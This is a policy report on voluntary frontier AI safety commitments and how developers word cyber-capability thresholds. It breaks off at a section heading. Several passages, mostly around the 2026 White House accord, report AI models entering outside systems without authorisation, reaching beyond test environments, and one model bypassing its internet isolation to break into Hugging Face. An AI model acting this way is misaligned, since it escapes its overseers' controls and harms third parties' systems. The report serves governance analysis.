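# Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments and how cyber-capability thresholds are set

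## Voluntary commitments, capability thresholds and the cyber terms they use

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that build AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Since 2023, many of them have promised governments to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping people do so, and to take precautions if they find any. These promises are mostly voluntary and usually use a threshold, which is a level of ability or risk, described in advance, at which the developer must take further measures.

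### Promises, policies, contracts and laws

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a developer to make. Developers usually give it to a government or draw it up with one. For example, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the document as a path towards a standard of self-regulation.

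A government normally can't punish a developer for breaking a voluntary commitment, as it could for breaking a law, or sue, as it could over a contract. The developer mainly risks its reputation and the goodwill of officials. Some of these commitments were meant to be temporary from the start. The companies that made the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

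Each developer sets out the working detail in its own frontier AI framework, a published policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it then does. Frameworks are separate from voluntary commitments, though many developers published a framework because they had promised to at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* sets out both the company's promises and its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023 and revised in February 2026. Companies can revise their frameworks because they write them themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found provisions for updating in all twelve frameworks then published.

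California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the developers still define the thresholds.

### The conditional rule

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments of the form "If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer delays release or further development if it needs time to put those mitigations in place. The paper's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. In a cyber version, the developer might commit that if tests show a model can break into a well-defended company network on its own, it will not release the model until ordinary users cannot get the model to do so.

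In practice the rule has two steps, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released with no extra protection. If it does, the developer then judges whether the safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring, access limits) reduce the remaining risk enough to go ahead. Crossing the first threshold therefore does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has two levels of this sort. A model at the "High" level must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level must have them during development.

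Tests are imperfect, and a model may do better with prompts or tools that its testers didn't try. The Carnegie Endowment therefore proposes a buffer, which means the developer acts when results suggest that the model is close to having the ability, without waiting for proof that it does.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for setting limits in advance because a company with a finished model has strong incentives to conclude that its risks are acceptable, and an earlier limit makes that harder. Conditional commitments also had political appeal, since people who expected dangerous models soon and people who expected them never could sign the same one. The sceptics thought it would require little more of them than some testing. That disagreement has largely ended for cyber capabilities. In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that even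 the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. By June 2026 the Forum's executive director had told a US House subcommittee that AI agents could find previously unknown software flaws on their own (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

### An imagined attack

The cyber thresholds use half a dozen terms from computer security, which one invented example can illustrate. A water company's engineers log in from home through a program bought from a software maker. The program has a mistake that, under certain conditions, lets in someone without a password. That mistake is a **vulnerability**, a flaw that an outsider can use for their own purposes. An **exploit** is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding a vulnerability and building a reliable exploit for it are separate skills, and a model can be better at one than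 the other.

If the software maker knows about the mistake, it can issue a correction, called a patch, which the water company installs to fix the flaw. A flaw that is unknown to anyone who could fix it has no patch and is called a **zero-day**, because the maker has had zero days to repair it.

Getting past the login page may give the attacker access to only one office computer, with no permission to change anything on it. To reach the pumps, the attacker needs a second flaw that grants administrator rights and a third that opens a path from the office network to the one controlling the machinery. An **exploit chain** is a series of exploits in which each makes the next possible. A **hardened target** is a system protected by current good security practice, such as a water company that installs patches promptly, requires a second proof of identity at login, keeps its two networks apart and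 monitors both for intruders. The attacker can still get in, but needs more and rarer flaws, and some luck to avoid detection.

Now suppose the attacker is a student who has taken one course in the subject. The student can find the login page with a search engine and free software, but needs an AI model's help to reach the pumps. **Uplift** is this improvement in what an attacker can do with the model, compared with other available tools.

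The size of a model's uplift depends on the baseline it is compared with, and developers have not agreed on one. The Frontier Model Forum found in June 2025 that Anthropic made its initial risk assessments against a fixed baseline from 2023, while Microsoft compared a model with whatever was currently available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A fixed baseline is steady, but a careful company may then have to guard an ability that attackers already get elsewhere. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten successive models each make an attack 5 per cent cheaper than it was with the tools available just before, no single release looks alarming, but the attack ends up costing about 40 per cent less.

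### Four kinds of threshold

Thresholds can be set on different properties, which vary in how easy they are to measure and how closely they correlate with harm.

A **compute threshold**, the easiest kind to measure, is a cutoff for the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its developer then has extra duties. A cyber version would require hacking tests for every model above that figure. Developers can forecast the number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to a model's hacking ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* notes that better data, optimisation and model design can raise a model's capabilities with no increase in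 compute. The rule could therefore miss a smaller model that is good at finding flaws, while testers spend their time on a large and harmless one. For this reason, a common recommendation is to use compute only as a first filter.

A **risk threshold** is a limit stated as the likelihood and size of harm. In a cyber example from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This is the quantity people care about, and other industries regulate by it. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Aviation regulators can work with such a figure because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted attacks, and attacks differ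 from mechanical failures because attackers choose their methods deliberately. To fill in Y, a developer would have to estimate how many criminals will get the model, how many of them will try to use it for attacks, and how well prepared their victims will be.

A **capability threshold** is a described level of ability at which a developer or government must take further action. For example, one way a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyber, as it stood in January 2026, was by being able to automate a whole operation from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. Testers can build a simulated network and see whether the model gets through, which is difficult but considerably easier than forecasting crime. However, ability alone does not determine harm, since the same ability does more damage when more people have access to it and fewer defenders are prepared.

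To set an **outcome threshold**, a developer names a result that it regards as intolerable, describes the ways someone could bring it about, and asks whether the model would make any of them possible. As of January 2026, Meta's cyber outcomes include the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice, and widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams. This approach keeps the focus on the harm, but according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), it is difficult to define and test scenarios that are both comprehensive and realistic.

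Organizations do not always use these labels as defined. Meta's first outcome reads much like OpenAI's capability, and METR counts Meta among the companies with capability thresholds, while the Forum lists it under outcomes. In 2023 OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds" although, as Koessler and colleagues point out, it defined them by what a model could do. It is safer to classify a threshold by what the developer would have to measure than by its name.

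### Why most companies chose capabilities

By METR's count, nine of the twelve published frameworks contained capability thresholds in December 2025, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains the preference for capability thresholds as a compromise, since capabilities are more closely related to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

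Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reached a similar view from outside the industry. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Most companies seem to have adopted the last part of this advice more readily than the first. When the three wrote in 2024, companies setting thresholds looked mostly at whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and hardly at how likely that harm was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict if attackers have no access to the model or defences have improved. It can also lead a company to unintentionally set a demanding limit for one danger and a lax one for another.

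Companies may also have a less technical reason to use capability thresholds, which they can publish without saying publicly how much damage is acceptable. Anyone who sets a risk threshold has to state that amount, in money or in lives, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to decide it.

### Why cyber is a hard case

Many technologies are dual-use, meaning that they serve both harmful and beneficial ends, but in computer security the two uses overlap unusually closely. The student and the water company's own security staff are both looking for the flaw, and they do the same work to find it. Their work differs only after that, when the student writes an exploit and the staff ask for a patch.

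Meserole's testimony shows how closely defensive and offensive cyber capabilities are linked. In a 2024 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days in open-source software with the leading models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20 that summer. Defenders made all these finds, and the software's users are safer as a result, but the same results would push a model towards a cyber threshold. Meserole also reports that groups with links to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents at several stages of attacks, and that fairly unskilled criminals have sold AI-written ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

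A test score for finding flaws measures an ability but does not show whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from it. If a developer responds to a high score by withholding the model from everyone, defenders cannot use it to find and fix flaws, so the Forum expects companies to weigh the benefit to defenders when they judge a model's cyber risk.

The other problem is that the difficulty of an attack changes over time. Once the software maker issues its patch, the student's exploit stops working against every customer who installs it, though the model that helped write the exploit is as capable as before. Meanwhile, new software brings new flaws. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an ability considered advanced today may be routine defensive practice in a few years. A threshold that mentions "hardened" targets or "best practice" partly adjusts to this, because the standard rises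 as security improves. But two testers working a year apart are then measuring against different standards, and the Forum found limited agreement on what best practice is even at a given time.

Poorly defended targets may be in more danger than hardened ones. Meserole expects AI to matter especially for small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which have thin defences and outdated systems. Skilled attackers may have passed them over because the reward did not justify the effort, but automation reduces that effort. A model could fail every test against a hardened network and still make it worthwhile to attack a few hundred small water companies that attackers had previously ignored.

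## What developers have promised governments, and which developers signed

Frontier AI developers have signed four main sets of safety promises since 2023: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, at the White House again in September 2026, and in Britain in December 2026. Many of the same companies signed each time, but only the Seoul signers promised to set thresholds and to hold a model back if they could not keep its risks below them. The 2026 White House accord has firmer promises about who checks a company's work, but no threshold.

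### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia.

The companies' first commitment was to red-team new models, which means having their own staff and outsiders attack the models in search of dangerous behaviour. In cybersecurity, one of the areas covered, testers were to examine how a model could help someone discover software flaws, exploit them or run an attack. The document notes that defenders might want the same abilities. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and to encourage outsiders to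 report flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on large problems such as disease and climate change.

The commitments applied only to models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. More importantly, the companies had agreed on what to look for but not on what to do if they found it. If testers saw a new model write working exploits, the company could report the result and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

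### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Ten months later, 16 developers promised to act on their test results by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. By 7 February 2025, the UK government had added 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, bringing the total to 20.

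The signers reaffirmed the eight White House practices almost item for item in an opening paragraph. Eight new numbered paragraphs follow, and the second and fourth concern thresholds.

In the second, each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Since the company sets the thresholds, it decides what is intolerable, though the wording leaves this unstated. The company must also assess whether a model has breached a threshold, monitor how close the model is to doing so, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

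Each company should define its thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The first 16 signers had six different home governments. None of these governments gained a veto, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide how much to consult its government. The signers also agreed that thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements their home governments had joined.

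Under the fourth paragraph, a company whose model reaches the risk threshold may keep developing and deploying it only if the company judges that the risk left after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the signers "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Therefore, if a model crosses a company's cyber threshold, and filters and access limits do not reduce the risk enough, the company has promised to stop developing the model and not to release it.

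On paper, this is the strongest promise that any of the four groups of signers made. Its weakness is that the company itself sets the threshold, runs the test, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether another safeguard might be enough, so a company that sets a very high threshold has promised very little. In a note at the end, the signers accepted one constraint on vague drafting: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Outsiders can at least check a published threshold against that requirement.

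The only commitment with a deadline was each signer's promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The companies could change their approaches as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. They could withhold details from the public if releasing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

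The commitments mention cybersecurity only as something signers will invest in to protect unreleased model weights. They do not list the severe risks for which a company must set thresholds, so a signer could have written a framework about biological weapons alone, and the companies that have cyber thresholds chose to include them.

### The shared thresholds that governments planned

Governments meant to narrow that freedom. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul agreeing to work on common thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. They planned to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society in time for the French summit. Their examples of severe risk included help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, but not cyberattacks.

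The Paris summit in February 2025 did not produce the planned common thresholds. France and about 60 other signatories adopted a declaration that dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability and jobs, and set no thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom, where most of the leading developers are based, refused to sign it. No later summit appears to have produced common thresholds.

This also weakened the companies' own commitments, because they had agreed to align their thresholds with international agreements, and none set a threshold for AI-assisted hacking. Academic groups have since proposed thresholds, as in the *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* of 2025, but companies are not required to adopt them.

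### The White House accord of September 2026

The next American agreement followed several incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Several AI executives had called for the industry to slow down.

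Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the first draft of Trump's AI industry pledge. According to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, the idea came from a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before the signing. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that the conversation was with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the guests invited to a White House lunch on 29 September. Administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch.

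President Trump signed the accord with Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord covers today's models.

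Apart from the signatures it fills one page. The companies made four commitments, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out nearly in full:

1. Each company will have robust internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
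2. An internal team will make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

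The six also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards. They added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

None of the four commitments sets a threshold or promises to set one. The first addresses two cyber risks. One is that a criminal could use a model's help, which is the concern behind cyber thresholds. For this risk, the companies promised only to monitor their models' cybersecurity capabilities, without saying what level of ability would require them to act. The other is that a model could break into something nobody asked it to, as had happened that summer. Here the companies promised a result, that their models will not hack in unintended ways.

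All six companies had also signed at Seoul, and nothing in the accord withdraws what they promised there. Any thresholds they have therefore still come from their own frameworks. Nvidia's framework is one of the three in which METR found no capability thresholds. An auditor might check a company against its framework if the company counts the framework among its controls, but the accord doesn't require the company to do so.

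### Those who attended and did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were both at the lunch. Stan gives no reason for either.

It is unclear why the two companies did not sign. Both had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, so they do not object to all voluntary promises. They might have considered themselves mainly suppliers of computing to other developers, although both also build their own models, and Nvidia, which is known chiefly for its chips, did sign. They may not have had enough time, since the text was only days old and a large company's lawyers usually want longer than that, but this is speculation.

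The accord was also an entirely American affair. None of the Seoul signers from Canada, France, South Korea, the Emirates or China took part.

### Deadlines for the accord

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it had acquired earlier in the year. The White House published the results that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three steps for each company to take by 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

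The date for the board committee is less firm. Each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Most of these deadlines are for setting things up. A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the dates "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which seems more accurate given that there is no known penalty for missing a deadline.

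### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

A British agreement of a different kind followed within days. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, then drafted ten principles. The signers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

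They agreed to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of it. Other principles cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and environmental protection. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and mentioned no thresholds, tests or dates in them. Most of the principles would be hard to object to, but the King said the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

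The principles are therefore of little use for working out when a developer will hold back a model that is good at hacking. They matter here mainly because Microsoft signed them, about ten weeks after it declined to sign in Washington.

### The four agreements compared

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | US Joint Commitment | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
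| **Government** | United States | United Kingdom and South Korea | United States | No government drafted it; the King convened the talks |
| **Signers** | 7 companies, then 15 by September 2023 | 16 companies, later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |
| **Thresholds required?** | No | Yes | No | None reported |
| **Who sets them** | Nobody | Each company, with advice from its home government and others "as appropriate" | Nobody | Nobody, as far as reported |
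| **Cyber named?** | Yes, as an area to test | Only as protection for model weights | Yes, as an ability to monitor and as behaviour to prevent | Not in the principles reported |
| **Deadlines** | None | Publish a framework by the French summit of February 2025 | None at signing; later 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None reported |
| **Enforcement** | None | None | None | Unclear whether binding |

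### Arguments over the 2026 accord

Zuckerberg and Amodei, who agree on little else about AI safety, both called the accord a start. Zuckerberg told reporters after the lunch that it was something "the whole industry could come to". Amodei had spent September urging the leading companies to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, as considering the job done and crediting Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility".

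The best argument for the accord is how quickly the companies reached it, going from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation, and Speaker Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, as Duball reported. Someone who expects models to become much more dangerous within months might reasonably prefer a weak promise now to a strong law in 2029. The accord also commits companies to an outside auditor and a board committee, neither of which was required of the Seoul signers.

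Critics can answer that the companies agreed so quickly because the drafters had left out the points they disagreed on. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a split among the executives. Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted safety measures to catch up, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. The accord opens by stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is Huang and Zuckerberg's position, and it contains nothing about pace. Even so, two of the largest companies involved did not sign it.

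Critics have objected most to the lack of enforcement. Basu summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump replied that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, but those agencies prosecute crimes, and failing to appoint a board committee is not a crime. Duball noted that Trump's list left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public and so would be better suited to dealing with a broken promise. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

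Auditors and directors may provide some enforcement, because they produce written findings, and an executive who ignores a written warning is in a worse position if something later goes wrong. I expect this to have some effect, though less than if the public could read the findings, which the six companies did not promise to publish. A defender of the accord could also point out that the signers themselves raised the possibility of legislation, but the administration has shown little interest in it. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

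It is also unclear how much the accord will change what the companies do. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the signers already followed several of these practices, including controls meant to stop models from launching cyberattacks. Such controls sometimes fail. OpenAI had them in place when one of its models bypassed the mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This failure counts against the first commitment more than the others. If a company's controls can fail without its noticing, it has good reason to pay outsiders to check them, so the accord might help most at whichever of the six had the least outside scrutiny.

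I think the vague wording is a more serious problem than the missing penalties, because even a government that wanted to enforce the accord would struggle to say when a company had broken it. The signers do not define "robust" controls or an "independent" auditor. The auditor assesses whether controls work "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company's only cyber control is a filter that blocks every request that names a well-known hacking tool. An auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended, even though the model would fully help any customer who describes an attack in ordinary English.

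The signers say the details will come from their regular meetings. Keeping technical definitions out of a document signed by company heads makes some sense, because a precise definition from September 2026 might be out of date by the spring. But the standards due in January 2027 are "internal", so each company will write its own. In November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had written to Clayton asking for common security standards and effective defences against AI-enabled attacks. Six sets of private standards would not meet that request unless the companies happen to agree on what level of hacking ability is dangerous, and their published frameworks have differed widely on this.

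## How companies word their cyber thresholds

A model reaches Amazon's cyber threshold if it gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift", beyond what public research and tools already offer, that enables them to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. In a single sentence, Amazon specifies the attacker, the amount of help, the baseline and the task, but not how well defended the target must be or how much damage must follow.

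Other companies fill in different components and leave different ones blank. The comparison below covers the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

### The wording, component by component

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds in January 2026, and at least one has changed since. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI still judged a new model by the old text on 1 September, and it is unclear whether a replacement has taken effect. The wording for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft is from the January collection, and they may also have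 revised it.

| | Who gets help | How much | Against what target | With how much autonomy | With what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | Moderately skilled attacker, with undergraduate-level knowledge | "Material uplift" over public research and tools | Not stated, but the flaws must be new and high-value | The model automates exploitation | Not stated |
| **Anthropic** (2025 wording, no longer in its policy) | Not stated | Attacks "significantly" enhanced or automated | Not stated | Help or automation, either is enough | "Destructive" attacks |
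| **Google DeepMind** | Not stated | "Sufficient uplift" | Not stated | Not stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| **Meta** | Not stated | Depends on whether the model "uniquely" enables the outcome | A fully patched company network, or popular and well-secured software | Automated | A compromised network, critical zero-days exploited before a patch, or widespread losses from fraud |
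| **Microsoft, High** | Low-to-medium-skilled attacker | "Meaningful uplift" | Critical infrastructure, as an example | Not stated | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| **Microsoft, Critical** | Low-skilled attacker, or a well-resourced expert | "Meaningful uplift" for the first, "enables" for the second | Hardened targets, for the expert | Not stated | Not stated |
| **OpenAI, High** | Not stated | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Reasonably hardened targets, or any "operationally relevant" flaw | Automated | Not stated |
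| **OpenAI, Critical** | Not stated | Not stated | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets generally | No human intervention, or only a high-level goal from a human | Not stated |

Some of what the cyber thresholds omit is covered elsewhere in the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's cyber text doesn't mention harm because the framework defines its two levels, High and Critical, once for all dangers. As METR quotes the framework, a High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". Amazon likewise applies its thresholds only to capabilities that could cause severe public safety risks.

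It is harder to explain why the cyber thresholds don't describe an attacker, because the same companies described one when they wrote about biology. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies a novice with basic relevant training, and measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Its High threshold for cyber specifies neither a person nor a baseline. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to attackers with low to medium resources, but its cyber threshold doesn't mention an attacker. One possible reason is that formal education is a poor guide to hacking skill. A biology degree is some evidence that a person can culture a virus, but many capable hackers never studied computing. Still, without a described attacker, testers have to decide for themselves whom to recruit for a trial.

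Wording outside the Forum can be looser still. Ten of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed named cyberattacks as a danger. One of the ten, from the Emirati developer G42, has a cyber threshold that applies when a model's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", which could include the ability to write a convincing email.

### How much uplift is significant

The words "significant", "meaningful" and "material" each appear in at least one of these frameworks in place of a number, and the companies do not define them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must therefore judge for themselves how much help is acceptable, which makes their decisions hard to compare. It suggests that the industry agree on a meaning.

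The phrase "meaningful uplift" can be read in several ways. Suppose researchers ask 100 computing students to break into a simulated company network, and two succeed using ordinary tools while six succeed with the model's help. The success rate has tripled, which sounds significant, but it has risen by only four percentage points, and 94 students have still failed. Suppose also that the students who succeed now take two days instead of ten. The time saved hardly matters if the threshold concerns who can carry out an attack, but it may be the more important result if the threshold concerns how many attacks a criminal can carry out in a year.

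How much a model helps attackers also depends on what they can already do without it. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks (methods of getting round a model's safeguards), as described by IT Brief New Zealand, uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that was made public in 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers an enormous advantage, but one that finds it today gives them none because ordinary scanning programs find it too.

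METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, sets a more exact threshold. A model enters its cyber tier if it can carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. The test is whether the model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Two laboratories could run that test and compare results. But it measures what a model does alone, so it is of little use for judging how much a model would help people like the students in the trial above. The template notes that a developer might want separate tiers for such help.

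Companies have a reasonable argument for wording their thresholds loosely. Microsoft, quoted by METR, prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible at a time when nobody understands these risks well. Fixed scores also become outdated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI then built a new test from more recent flaws because it was worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. If a developer had set its threshold at 90 per cent on ExploitBench, a model might have crossed it by remembering answers.

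That is a good argument against writing a score into a policy for years, but a weaker one against saying, a month before testing a particular model, which results would count as significant. A company could keep the word "significant" in its framework and publish a specific number for each model before testing it. Without a step like this, the people who decide what "significant" means will usually have already seen the results, which thresholds were meant to prevent.

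### The two thresholds companies share

The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members typically use variations of two cyber thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. It crosses the second if it can carry out an attack from start to finish without a human. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus.

Both wordings describe a way around the shortage of skilled attackers. Attacking a well-run network currently takes expertise that a limited number of people have. A model that teaches or guides novices increases that number. A model that works alone removes the need for a person and, unlike a human team, can attack many targets at once and at any hour.

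The companies seem to agree less in their own wording than the Forum's two shared thresholds suggest. Only Amazon and Microsoft mention an attacker of limited skill, and Amazon's attacker has studied the subject at undergraduate level. Only Meta and OpenAI describe a model carrying out an attack end to end. Anthropic's 2025 wording covered both "automating" attacks and merely enhancing them, and Google DeepMind's is general enough to include either shared threshold and much else. However, the Forum claims only that companies use variations on the two thresholds, and its table leaves out any thresholds on which they differ.

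Zero-days are a more common element than either. Five of the six companies refer to finding new flaws or exploiting them, with Google DeepMind again the exception. This matters because a model can become very good at finding flaws well before it can move through a network, and the thresholds treat that skill differently. It is most of what Amazon's threshold requires, while Microsoft lists it as one example of how a model might help with a destructive attack. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can discover flaws and exploit them automatically, and one of the two ways to reach Critical is to develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened systems without human intervention.

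Meta is also the only company that names fraud as an outcome. Fraud requires no hacking skill, so a model that failed every technical test could still bring it about.

### Why Anthropic treated cyber differently

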